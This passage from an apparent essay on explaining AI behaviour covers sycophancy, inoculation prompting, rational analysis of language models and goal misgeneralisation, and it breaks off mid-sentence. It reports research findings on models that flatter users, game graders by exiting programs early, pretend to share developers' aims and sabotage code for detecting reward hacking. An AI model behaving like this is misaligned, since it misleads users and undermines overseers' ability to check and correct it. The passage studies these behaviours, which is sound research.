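An accidental version occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Tests before release had looked good, and a trial suggested that users liked the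 new version, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

This explanation fits Wright's pattern and names a feedback process. It also fits an earlier finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and it didn't publish a comparison in which only the ratings differed. Returning to the old model reversed all the changes at once. The account is therefore a plausible hypothesis about why the flattery increased, but we can't tell from it how much of the increase came from the thumbs-up button.

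More controlled evidence comes from *inoculation prompting*, in which the training examples include an instruction to show the trait that researchers don't want the model to keep. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters, so the two features always occurred together, as in the two-input example. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, without changing the answers, and later tested the model without the instruction, it answered in capitals but in English.

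Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. The formula for next-token loss shows why this could work. If the model gives probability *p* to the correct token, the loss −log *p* pushes up that token's score with a strength of 1 − *p*. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05. The capital letters remain surprising, so training continues to push for them. In a separate paper with the same main title, Nevan Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it worked as an inoculation, as this explanation would predict.

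The same technique had a larger effect in an experiment on *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible. One trick was to make a program exit early in a way that the grader counted as a pass. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse things on unrelated tests, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

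Preventing the model from cheating in training prevented this wider misbehaviour, so the rewarded cheating was one of its causes. The researchers also repeated the training with one line added to the prompt, saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time and was rewarded for it, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

In a related experiment without rewards, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers containing insecure code that the user hadn't asked for (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The resulting model gave malicious or alarming answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. A model trained on the same kind of code showed almost none of this behaviour if the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

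The reward alone can't explain these differences, because the reward for cheating was the same whether or not the prompt permitted it. It does explain the cheating fairly well. The model cheats because cheating raised the reward, and it stops learning to cheat if the researchers block the cheats. But nothing in the programming tasks rewarded sabotaging safety research, so what sabotage achieved in training can't explain why the model does it. The sabotage is a by-product of training that selected something else, so it has no selected function in Wright's sense, and it would be false to say that training selected the model for sabotage.

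MacDiarmid and colleagues think that the pretrained model already associated cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, and that permission weakened the association. Tan and colleagues' explanation may also apply, since a model that has permission to cheat probably cheats more from the start and has less to learn. The results don't clearly distinguish these two explanations, and doing so might require evidence about what changed inside the model. But the permission can be observed without looking inside the model. A better functional explanation of the sabotage could be that training rewarded cheating in a setting where cheating looked forbidden, and that the starting model tended to extend forbidden cheating to other misconduct. This explanation still leaves out the weights and activations. It needs more evidence than an appeal to reward alone, because the claim about the starting model's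 tendencies has to be supported separately. The researchers found that support by training the model again under a different prompt.

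## Explaining behaviour by the task the model was trained on

To explain a trait by selection, we start with the trait, such as flattery or cheating, and look back for what training rewarded. Researchers can also start with the training objective and data, work out how a system that did the task well would behave, and check whether the model behaves that way. This *task-based explanation* doesn't require access to the weights, but it assumes that the model does its training task nearly as well as possible.

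### Rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson called this method *rational analysis* in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), where he applied it to people. It goes roughly like this:

1. Specify the goal of the system.
2. Describe the environment in which the system pursues that goal.
3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on its computation.
4. Derive the best behaviour under those conditions.
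5. Compare this with what people actually do.
6. If the two don't match, revise the assumptions and try again.

For example, people forget new material quickly at first and then more slowly. Anderson and Lael Schooler suggested in 1991 that a good memory would keep information available according to how likely we are to need it. They estimated this likelihood using words in *New York Times* headlines. The chance that a word would appear again fell steeply in the days after its last appearance and then levelled off, much like the curve of forgetting. Forgetting at that rate is therefore sensible for a memory that can't keep everything ready, however the brain does it.

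*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to language models. The goal is the training task, the environment is the training data, and the architecture sets the limits on computation. For most large language models, the problem is to predict the next word of internet text with a transformer. People mostly use these models for other things, but McCoy and colleagues expect the original task to leave traces. They compare this to human back pain, which some biologists attribute partly to a body plan we inherited from ancestors that walked on four legs.

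### Evidence against how common an answer is

A model that predicts text well has to know which strings of words are common. This knowledge should be irrelevant to a task with only one correct answer, such as decoding a cipher, but McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would affect the answers anyway. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

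P(output) is the *prior*, or how probable the output is before we look at the input. P(input | output) is the *likelihood*, or how well the input fits that output. P(input) is the same for every candidate output, so the best candidate is the one with the largest product of likelihood and prior.

In the cipher known as rot-13, the writer replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, starting again at A after Z. "Owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose that a coded sentence about building a bridge ends with "their bjy", and that the model decodes letters well but not perfectly, so the evidence favours "owl" over "own" by 0.9 to 0.1. Suppose also that the priors are 0.02 for "owl" and 0.98 for "own". The probability of "owl" given the evidence is

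(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.16

So "own" is much more probable, even though the evidence favours "owl". With equal priors, the probability of "owl" would be 0.9.

| Support that the evidence gives the correct word | Correct word is rare (prior 0.02) | Equal priors | Correct word is common (prior 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 | Over 0.999 |
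| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.999 | Over 0.999 |

The prior matters only because a neural network's estimates are rarely perfect, and judging by the table, it should matter less as the network gets better at decoding. "Own" is also a reasonable guess by the standard of the training task, because a text that seems to read "their owl" usually contains a mistake.

McCoy and colleagues claim that a language model's problem has the structure of a prior and a likelihood, so a good solution should behave as if it calculates both, whether or not it actually does. This places their explanation at Marr's computational level.

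### The first large test

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a short program could do without data on word frequency. They took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, made them less probable by replacing some words with odd but grammatical ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make them even less probable. In other tests, they compared a common version of a task with a rare version that seemed no harder.

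| Task | Condition that the theory predicts is easier | GPT-4's accuracy | Comparison condition | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 51% | Answer is shuffled words | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | Answer is shuffled words | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 83% | Answer is shuffled words | 2% |
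| Forming acronyms | Answer is a common word | 76% | Answer is a rare word | 67% |
| Forming acronyms | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of three | 76% | Shift of two | 2% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

The cipher results are hard to explain by difficulty. Anyone who can shift letters by one place or three should also be able to shift them by two, yet GPT-4 scored 82% on shifts of one and close to zero on shifts of two. Shifts of one, three and thirteen are the most common on the internet. People use the shift of thirteen, called rot-13, to hide spoilers on forums, and Julius Caesar used a shift of three.

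Sorting provided a check. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but "ascending" and "descending" come up about equally often. If frequency explains performance, GPT-4 should sort numbers about equally well in either direction, and it did, scoring 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending.

The most telling experiment tested a prediction about which mistakes the models would make. McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar but unlikely word, then encoded the result in rot-13. If the models favour probable text, they should restore the original word when decoding. Both models gave the more probable word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 turned "their owl" into "their own", and a plan to collaborate with "otters" into one to collaborate with "others". An account that predicted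 only low accuracy would not explain these particular errors.

These results support the claim that probability affects the models' answers, but not all of them support next-word prediction as the reason. A network trained on a million examples of rot-13 and a hundred of rot-2 would probably be better at rot-13 whatever its training objective was, so the effect of task frequency is mostly evidence about the data. The otters example is better evidence about the objective, because next-word prediction rewards knowing what usually comes next. Even so, people also overlook misprints when they expect a different word, so the effect isn't unique to systems trained this way.

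The comparisons also measure relative difficulty, not what models can or can't do. McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and accepted that a model might do much better if it worked through the steps.

### Whether the effect persists

Writing out the reasoning step by step raises a model's accuracy but doesn't remove the effect of the answer's probability. Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and R. Thomas McCoy (2024) asked models to decode shift ciphers this way and found that GPT-4's accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. McCoy and colleagues extended their tests to five models from four companies in the journal version of the original study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024).

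OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024 allowed a harder test of the theory. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, so next-word prediction was no longer the only important influence on it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated a selection of their tests on the model in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

o1 did much better overall, but the probability of the answer still mattered on all four tasks that tested it. Its accuracy on ciphers was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable ones, a gap of 45 percentage points compared with GPT-4's 38. The larger gap is consistent with the idea that the prior should matter less to a better decoder, because a sentence counts as correct only if every word is right. If we assume, roughly, that each sentence has ten words and that errors are independent,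 GPT-4 got about 93% of words right in probable sentences and 82% in improbable ones, while o1 got about 99% and 93%, so the gap per word fell by nearly half.

Task frequency mattered much less than before. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones. McCoy and colleagues suspected that these tests had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word to be sorted began with the letter *i*, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also decoded a shift of thirteen better than a shift of twelve, except when the answers were highly probable.

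OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens it used, so the researchers could use token counts much as Sternberg used response times. The model used more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although its accuracy was at least 99.9% in both cases. A measure of effort can therefore reveal an effect that no longer appears in accuracy.

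McCoy and colleagues don't seem to have repeated these tests on the models of 2025 and 2026, which are much stronger than o1-preview, and there is little direct evidence about these newer models. *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark of decryption problems, classified models' mistakes. On rot-13 messages, 38% of the mistakes were errors in names and 1% were failures of reasoning. We would expect this if models rely on context, since context gives little help with an unfamiliar name. But the benchmark didn't compare probable and improbable answers to otherwise similar problems, and names may be hard for other reasons.

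*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related bias in a task about meaning. "She was building a house" doesn't imply that she finished it, but models tended to infer that she did, especially with verbs of creation. Their internal representations did distinguish "was building" from "built", so the paper suggests that an expectation from training that building projects succeed overrides this distinction when the models answer. A task-based explanation could have predicted the bias from the outputs and the training data, but the suggestion about the stage at which it arises needed evidence from inside the models.

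The effect was therefore weaker in the first generation of reasoning models but still present, and similar biases appear in later studies. The strongest models probably still show it on problems hard enough to leave them uncertain, but no one appears to have measured this. It should be absent when a model answers by writing and running a short program, because the program's output doesn't depend on which words are common.

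### Predicting a model throughout its training

The experiments on commercial models test the direction of an effect. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues instead tried to predict the actual probabilities that small transformers produce at every stage of training, without using the models' weights.

One of their set-ups uses urns of coloured balls. During training, the transformer sees sequences of draws, with each sequence coming from one urn in a fixed collection, and learns to predict the next ball. It could use a *memorising* strategy, inferring which training urn the draws probably came from, or a *generalising* strategy, estimating the mixture of colours from the draws alone. The generalising strategy also works for urns that were not in training.

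Suppose there are two training urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 70%, and a sequence so far has six reds in ten draws. The memorising strategy assigns a probability of about 97% to the second urn and gives red a probability of 0.69 on the next draw. If every mixture is treated as equally likely at the start, the generalising strategy gives red a probability of (6 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.58. A transformer that outputs 0.65 is behaving as if it put about two-thirds of its weight on memorising.

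Wurgaft and colleagues predicted this weight by treating training as a gradual comparison of the two strategies. Roughly,

log(weight on memorising / weight on generalising) = *n* × (advantage in fit) − (extra complexity)

where *n* grows with the amount of training. Memorising fits the training sequences better because they really do come from a limited set of urns, but it is more complex because it requires a record of every urn. The cost in complexity dominates early on, so the model generalises. The advantage in fit keeps adding up, so the model may later switch to memorising.

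The formula also implies that the switch to memorising takes disproportionately longer as the number of urns grows. Suppose that memorising improves the fit by 0.01 per sequence and has an extra complexity of 500. The two strategies are then level after 500/0.01 = 50,000 sequences. If we double the number of urns, the record gets longer, and memorising helps less because the urns cover the possible mixtures more fully. If the extra complexity is now 1,000 and the advantage 0.005, the strategies are level only after 200,000 sequences, four times as many. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted this pattern as the number of training tasks grew, and their transformers behaved that way.

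The researchers describe the formula's overall fit as almost perfect, both for the urns and for similar experiments with linear regression and classification. This is much stronger evidence than a difference between two averages, because the same formula had to fit models trained for different lengths of time on different numbers of tasks. The study is also closer to an experiment on causes, because the researchers varied the training themselves.

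To apply the method, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a few constants to the transformers' outputs. They knew which two strategies to compare because the tasks were simple enough to solve mathematically, but nobody can write down the ideal strategy for predicting internet text. The good fit also doesn't show that a transformer contains separate memorising and generalising parts, because a single set of weights could produce the intermediate answers without keeping the strategies separate.

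Complexity also plays a larger part here than it did in Anderson's method. A system with unlimited resources, optimised only to fit the training data, would memorise it. To explain why the transformers generalise before they memorise, Wurgaft and colleagues had to assume that transformers start out biased towards simple strategies. This is an assumption about transformers and how they learn as well as about the task.

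### Whether the training recipe is the explanation

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording defend a broader version of this approach in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019). They note that a programmer can write a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights. People can only reason about things compact enough to hold in mind or write in a textbook. Lillicrap and Kording therefore think that the training objective, architecture and learning rule may be what we can understand about a network, and that a description of the trained weights may never be short enough for us to grasp.

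Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, thinks this changes the question. The code explains how a network came to recognise objects (an etiological explanation), while many neuroscientists want to know how its parts work together when it recognises them (a constitutive explanation). Thompson welcomes questions about training but warns against favouring explanations because they are easy to understand. The true explanation may be complicated, and a network that nobody can understand now may become easier to understand as research improves.

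The contrast between 100 lines of code and millions of weights is also a little unfair, because the code does nothing without data. The same code can produce a network that recognises birds or one that recognises tumours, depending on the photographs used in training. Most of what the network learns comes from those photographs, which take up far more space than the code. The code is short partly because it refers to the data without describing them. It can still explain general features that many networks share, but to explain why one network misclassifies a particular photograph, we would have to find out what was in its training data.

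Even together, the training recipe and the data don't explain a model's behaviour unless we can work out their consequences. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that researchers are beginning to do this. It notes that the architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight at every step. The obstacle, it argues, is that these ingredients interact in complicated ways. It calls for a "learning mechanics" that would derive a network's important properties from the four ingredients, much as physics derives the motion of objects from forces.

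Rational analysis leaves out the fourth ingredient, the learning rule. Researchers who use it assume that training finds a good solution, then work out what a good solution would do. This isn't enough to explain the model's behaviour if the task has many equally good solutions, as in the example of the cow and the grass.

Among the evidence that such a theory is possible, the paper cites simple networks whose training can be solved exactly. In 2013 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli analysed networks that only multiply and add. If such a network has two layers, the strength *u* with which it has learned a pattern grows, in suitable units, at a rate of

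2*u*(*s* − *u*)

where *s* is the pattern's strength in the data. When *u* is tiny, growth is slow even if there is a lot left to learn, so learning stalls and then speeds up. Starting from *u* = 0.001, a pattern with *s* = 2 is half learned after about 1.9 units of time, and one with *s* = 1 after about 3.5. The network therefore learns broad distinctions before fine ones if the broad ones are stronger in the data. The training objective alone doesn't tell us this, because the best solution includes both patterns.

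Learning mechanics would explain a different kind of fact from the ones McCoy and colleagues studied. Its proponents mostly want to predict averages, such as how a model's loss falls as it gets larger, and don't expect to describe everything. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each field to help the other. The theory could explain why networks in general learn common patterns first, but we would still need to study the text and the model to explain why GPT-4 wrote "others" instead of "otters". Learning mechanics also aims to predict weights and internal representations, so it would be a functional explanation only where it deals with behaviour alone.

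### Capacities that have no task of their own

A task-based explanation can go wrong by starting from the wrong task. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko makes this criticism of neuroscientists who train a network to do something people can do, then treat the network as a model of how the brain does it. This approach makes sense only if evolution or learning optimised the brain for the same thing, and she describes three ways this condition can fail to hold.

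The ability may be a side effect. A scientist who had never seen a lightbulb might notice that it gets hot and try to explain this by building a good heater. She would end up with a radiator, which works quite differently because the bulb is designed to give light. Similarly, brains didn't evolve to play chess, so we shouldn't expect a program optimised for chess to work like a human player.

The task may instead be too narrow. A network trained only to distinguish zebras from tigers could label anything black and white a zebra. People can't rely on that rule, because they also have to distinguish zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings. Finally, the training examples may be unnatural. One influential network learned to recognise objects from pictures that placed them on unrelated backgrounds, whereas people learn about objects in their usual surroundings.

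Her warning also applies to trained models. GPT-4 can decode ciphers as a side effect of learning to predict text. If we assumed that training had optimised it for decoding, we would wrongly expect it to handle a shift of two as well as a shift of three. McCoy and colleagues avoided this mistake by starting from next-word prediction, so the warning supports their approach more than it undermines it. The objection applies more strongly to anyone who explains a chatbot's answers by asking how an ideal doctor or lawyer would answer, unless the developers also trained the chatbot to do that work.

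Developers increasingly train models on particular kinds of work, such as mathematics and programming, so some abilities now have their own training task. But each model still uses one set of weights for those abilities and everything else it learned. Neither o1's training in reasoning nor its training in next-word prediction is enough on its own to predict how it behaves. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a complete analysis has to include every kind of optimisation that developers applied to the system.

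Elber-Dorozko also raises what philosophers call the *grain problem*. We can describe the same training pressure broadly or narrowly, and there may be no principled way to choose. For example, we could say that training optimised GPT-4 to predict internet text, to predict forum posts, or to decode the rot-13 messages in those posts. All three descriptions are true in a sense, since the loss included all of that text, but they lead us to expect different behaviour, which we can test. The failure on shifts of two suggests that "decode shift ciphers" is the wrong description, because it groups together several tasks that were unequal in training.

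She doesn't think the method is hopeless. In some birds, a group of brainstem cells locates a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear, much as the Jeffress model proposed. Researchers devised that model to solve the problem, not to describe known brain cells. Evolution also plausibly optimised for locating sounds, which may be why the approach worked.

### Adjusting the task to fit the result

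In the sixth step of Anderson's rational analysis, researchers revise their assumptions when a prediction fails. Critics object that this makes the method too easy, because researchers with enough freedom to choose the goal and the environment can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

A well-known reasoning puzzle shows how this can happen. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has a 2 on the other side. The correct answer is A and 7, because only an A without a 2 would break the rule. Most people choose A alone or A and 2. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that people look for the most informative evidence about whether As and 2s go together. If both are rare, turning over the 2 is more informative than turning over the 7, which makes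 A and 2 a good choice.

This may well be true, and it led to further predictions about what happens when the letters and numbers are common. But Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis complained in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that researchers often choose priors, likelihoods and goals after they have seen the data. A *just-so story*, named after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, is a plausible but untested account of what something is for.

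Researchers have less freedom to reinterpret a trained model's task after a failed prediction, because engineers wrote down the training objective and chose the data. Researchers can't decide, for example, that GPT-4's training had really been about something other than text. They can still adjust other assumptions, as McCoy and colleagues sometimes did. GPT-4 decoded ciphers that shift letters by one or three places better than it decoded rot-13, although rot-13 was by far the most common of the three in the web text they counted. They suggested that OpenAI's training data might contain a different mixture of documents. That is possible, but OpenAI hasn't published the data, so outsiders can't check.

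Some of GPT-4's errors also didn't fit the original prediction. For example, it decoded a sentence about a "decision" as one about a "decryption", a less common word. McCoy and colleagues attributed this to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and so made related words more likely. The explanation is sensible, but it means an improbable word can fit the theory as well as a probable one if something in the prompt could have suggested it.

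The o1 results have a similar weakness. McCoy and colleagues write that both the improvement and the remaining effect are consistent with their approach, because o1's training included reasoning and probably a lot of next-word prediction. If the effect had disappeared, they could have said that training on reasoning had outweighed the rest. Their approach predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, so it would have been hard to refute with results from o1, although better performance on rare answers than on common ones would have counted strongly against it.

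The charge is much weaker against predictions that researchers make before seeing the results and that rule out most alternatives. The list of expected wrong words was such a prediction, since GPT-4 could have made many other mistakes. So was the prediction that sorting numbers would show almost no effect. Wurgaft and colleagues went further by predicting how the size of an effect would change with the training. Explanations that trace invented facts to the statistics of the training task have to meet the same standard.

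Researchers could also test the question about ciphers directly by training two models on the same text, except that in one copy they re-encode most of the rot-13 messages as rot-2. If the frequency of the task explains the difference in accuracy, the model trained on the altered copy should be better at rot-2 than at rot-13. If it were still better at rot-13, nobody could defend the explanation by speculating about what OpenAI's data contains, because the researchers would have chosen the training data themselves.

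## Explaining behaviour by a goal

Rational analysis starts from what developers trained a system to do, but we often explain behaviour without such knowledge. If a woman runs along a platform towards a train whose doors are closing, we say that she wants to catch it, and we don't need to know about her upbringing or her nerve cells to say so. *Goal ascription* explains a system's behaviour by treating it as pursuing a goal based on the information it has. People readily explain machines this way too, as shown by the raters who liked explanations of self-driving vehicles that mentioned purposes. It is difficult to say when such an explanation is true.

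### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he called *stances*. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes the thing has a certain design and is working properly. As Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld explain, we can predict what a button on an alarm clock will do by tracing the current through the electronics, or just by assuming the clock works as alarm clocks should.

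We take the *intentional stance* when we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it wants, and then predict that it will do whatever would best achieve its goals if those beliefs are true. One of Dennett's early examples was a chess computer. Nobody could predict its moves by calculating voltages, and even its programmer would struggle to work through the program by hand. But a good player who assumes that the computer is trying to win can often predict its next move by looking for the best one.

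Dennett held that this kind of success is all it takes to have goals and beliefs. He answered the objection that this lets in too much, such as a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is. He said that ascribing this desire to the lectern adds nothing to our predictions, because we could already predict that a heavy object would stay put.

A being who knew enough physics might say the same about people. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he phoned in an order for 500 shares. He thought they would still miss that countless other movements, even another person's, would have had the same effect on the market. Citing the stockbroker's goal identifies what all these movements have in common.

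Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld quote a comparison by William James. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and Romeo moves straight towards Juliet. If someone builds a wall in between, the filings press against it, but Romeo climbs over or finds a way round. Knowing a system's goal is therefore most useful for predicting what it will do when its usual route no longer works. This suggests testing a claim about a goal by changing the situation so that the old movements no longer lead to it, and seeing what the system does.

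### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that would seem to pass Dennett's test without wanting or believing anything. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would be useful for anyone talking to the machine to treat it as a person with opinions and aims, even though it only looks up entries in a table. Block used the example against behavioural tests of intelligence, but it works equally well against behavioural tests for goals.

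Dennett replied to this kind of example that the table would be impossibly large. Suppose a person could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns. The table would have to cover 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that copes with so many situations must produce its answers in a way that needs less storage, so its success is good evidence that it isn't just looking them up.

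Block had accepted that nobody could build his machine, and claimed only that it was logically possible. That may be enough to show that "intelligent" doesn't simply mean "behaves intelligently". Dennett's reply seems good enough for explaining systems that exist, but only if they face a great many situations. A device that steers towards a light on its left or right needs a table with only two entries. Here Dennett would have to fall back on his answer about the lectern, that attributing a goal to the device adds nothing, because the table already predicts everything it does.

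### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. For a known goal, the calculation goes like this:

1. Describe the goal as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome.
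2. For each level of success at the goal, from the worst possible to the best, find the most random way of acting that achieves it. This is the "maximum entropy" part. It assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how well it does.
3. Find the level that best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract the score of a predictor that treats every option as equally likely.

If the system makes a single choice, the predictors in the second step all have the same form. They give option *d* the probability

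exp(β*U*(*d*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*d*′))

where *U*(*d*) is the expected utility of *d*, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures competence. When β is 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the best option becomes almost certain.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 90% of the time, and that getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best predictor has a β of about 1.10, which makes it expect the mouse to choose the cheese 90% of the time. Using natural logarithms, its average score is

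0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 ≈ −0.325

A uniform guess scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.693, so the mouse's MEG is about 0.37 *nats*, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A predictor scores lower if it is more confident than the behaviour supports. One that expected the mouse to choose the cheese 99% of the time would beat the uniform guess by only 0.22 nats.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG in nats |
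|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

We can read these numbers as amounts of evidence. If the mouse chooses the cheese in nine trials out of ten, the best goal-based predictor gives that record about 40 times the probability that a uniform guess does. The mouse in the last row also has a positive score, because a mouse that reliably avoids cheese isn't moving at random. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who objects to this can give such scores a minus sign.

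MEG uses only a system's behaviour, so it doesn't require access to the weights or activations. A recording of the behaviour isn't always enough, because researchers also need to try other ways of acting in the same environment to find out what those would have achieved.

MEG departs from Dennett in one respect, because it compares the goal with random guessing rather than with the best explanation that doesn't mention goals. A mouse that always finds the cheese therefore gets the maximum score, and so would a device with a two-entry table. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) is closer to Dennett because it estimates whether a system is more likely to be an agent or "just a device".

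The score also depends on which outcomes researchers consider. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A low score may also mean only that researchers didn't consider the right outcome.

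Even a high score may not identify the goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the outcome. Suppose a student can enter a profession only by passing an exam. The aim of passing the exam will predict her studying at least as well as the aim of entering the profession. To tell the two aims apart, we would have to see whether she still studied for the exam if the profession stopped requiring it.

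A small experiment by MacDermott and colleagues produced a similar ambiguity. They calculated the best way for an agent to cross a grid and reach a rewarded area without falling off a cliff, then enlarged the area from one square to several. They scored how strongly the agent's behaviour suggested that it was aiming at a given goal. The score for the actual reward fell when the area grew, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed high when they used the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal that covered only those squares predicted its movements better than the reward it was built to maximise.

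### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments on trained agents show how much this ambiguity can matter. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and other obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else was rewarded. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. In the test, the researchers put it in a random reachable place.

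The agents could still get past the obstacles, but they tended to miss the coin and run to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills under distribution shift but uses them for something its designers didn't intend. An agent that had become incompetent would have fallen into a pit or run into a monster.

On the training levels, an agent that got the coin also reached the end, so its behaviour there couldn't show which was its goal, much as the two-input example didn't distinguish between cows and grass. MEG calculated on those levels would not have distinguished between the two goals either. When Langosco and colleagues separated them by training further agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place, the agents missed the coin less often as the proportion of such levels rose. Shah, Varma and colleagues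 repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports a training method with which an agent learned to go for the coin without receiving rewards on levels where the coin had moved. The agent kept learning on those levels, so it could encounter coins that were not at the end. But it could not learn which one the designers cared about just from seeing the coin and the end of the level apart, so something else in the method must have favoured the coin.

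Whether a case counts as misgeneralisation also depends on what the designers wanted. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they went for the gem. This is a mistake if the designers wanted lines, but not if they wanted yellow things, and the training rewards were consistent with either aim.

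Moving the coin shows that the CoinRun agents weren't pursuing it, but doesn't show that they had the *goal* of reaching the end. They may instead have had a habit of moving right and jumping over whatever was in the way. An obstacle like James's wall could help distinguish the two. If the only route to the end first went left, an agent with the goal should take it, at least if it could see the route, while an agent with the habit should get stuck.

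### Being rewarded and aiming at reward

Training kept the CoinRun agents' tendency to run right because it led to reward, yet in the test they ran past the coin, the only object that gave any. They are a counterexample to the claim, often made by people who know how reinforcement learning works, that a trained agent "wants reward".

Alex Turner argued for this distinction in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing its task without reward. For example, if we reward an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimiser would give up the pizza to get the reward. This definition concerns only what the agent chooses, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally.

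Turner thinks we shouldn't expect training to produce such agents automatically, because of what reward does during training. In one of the simplest methods, REINFORCE, each step changes the weights by

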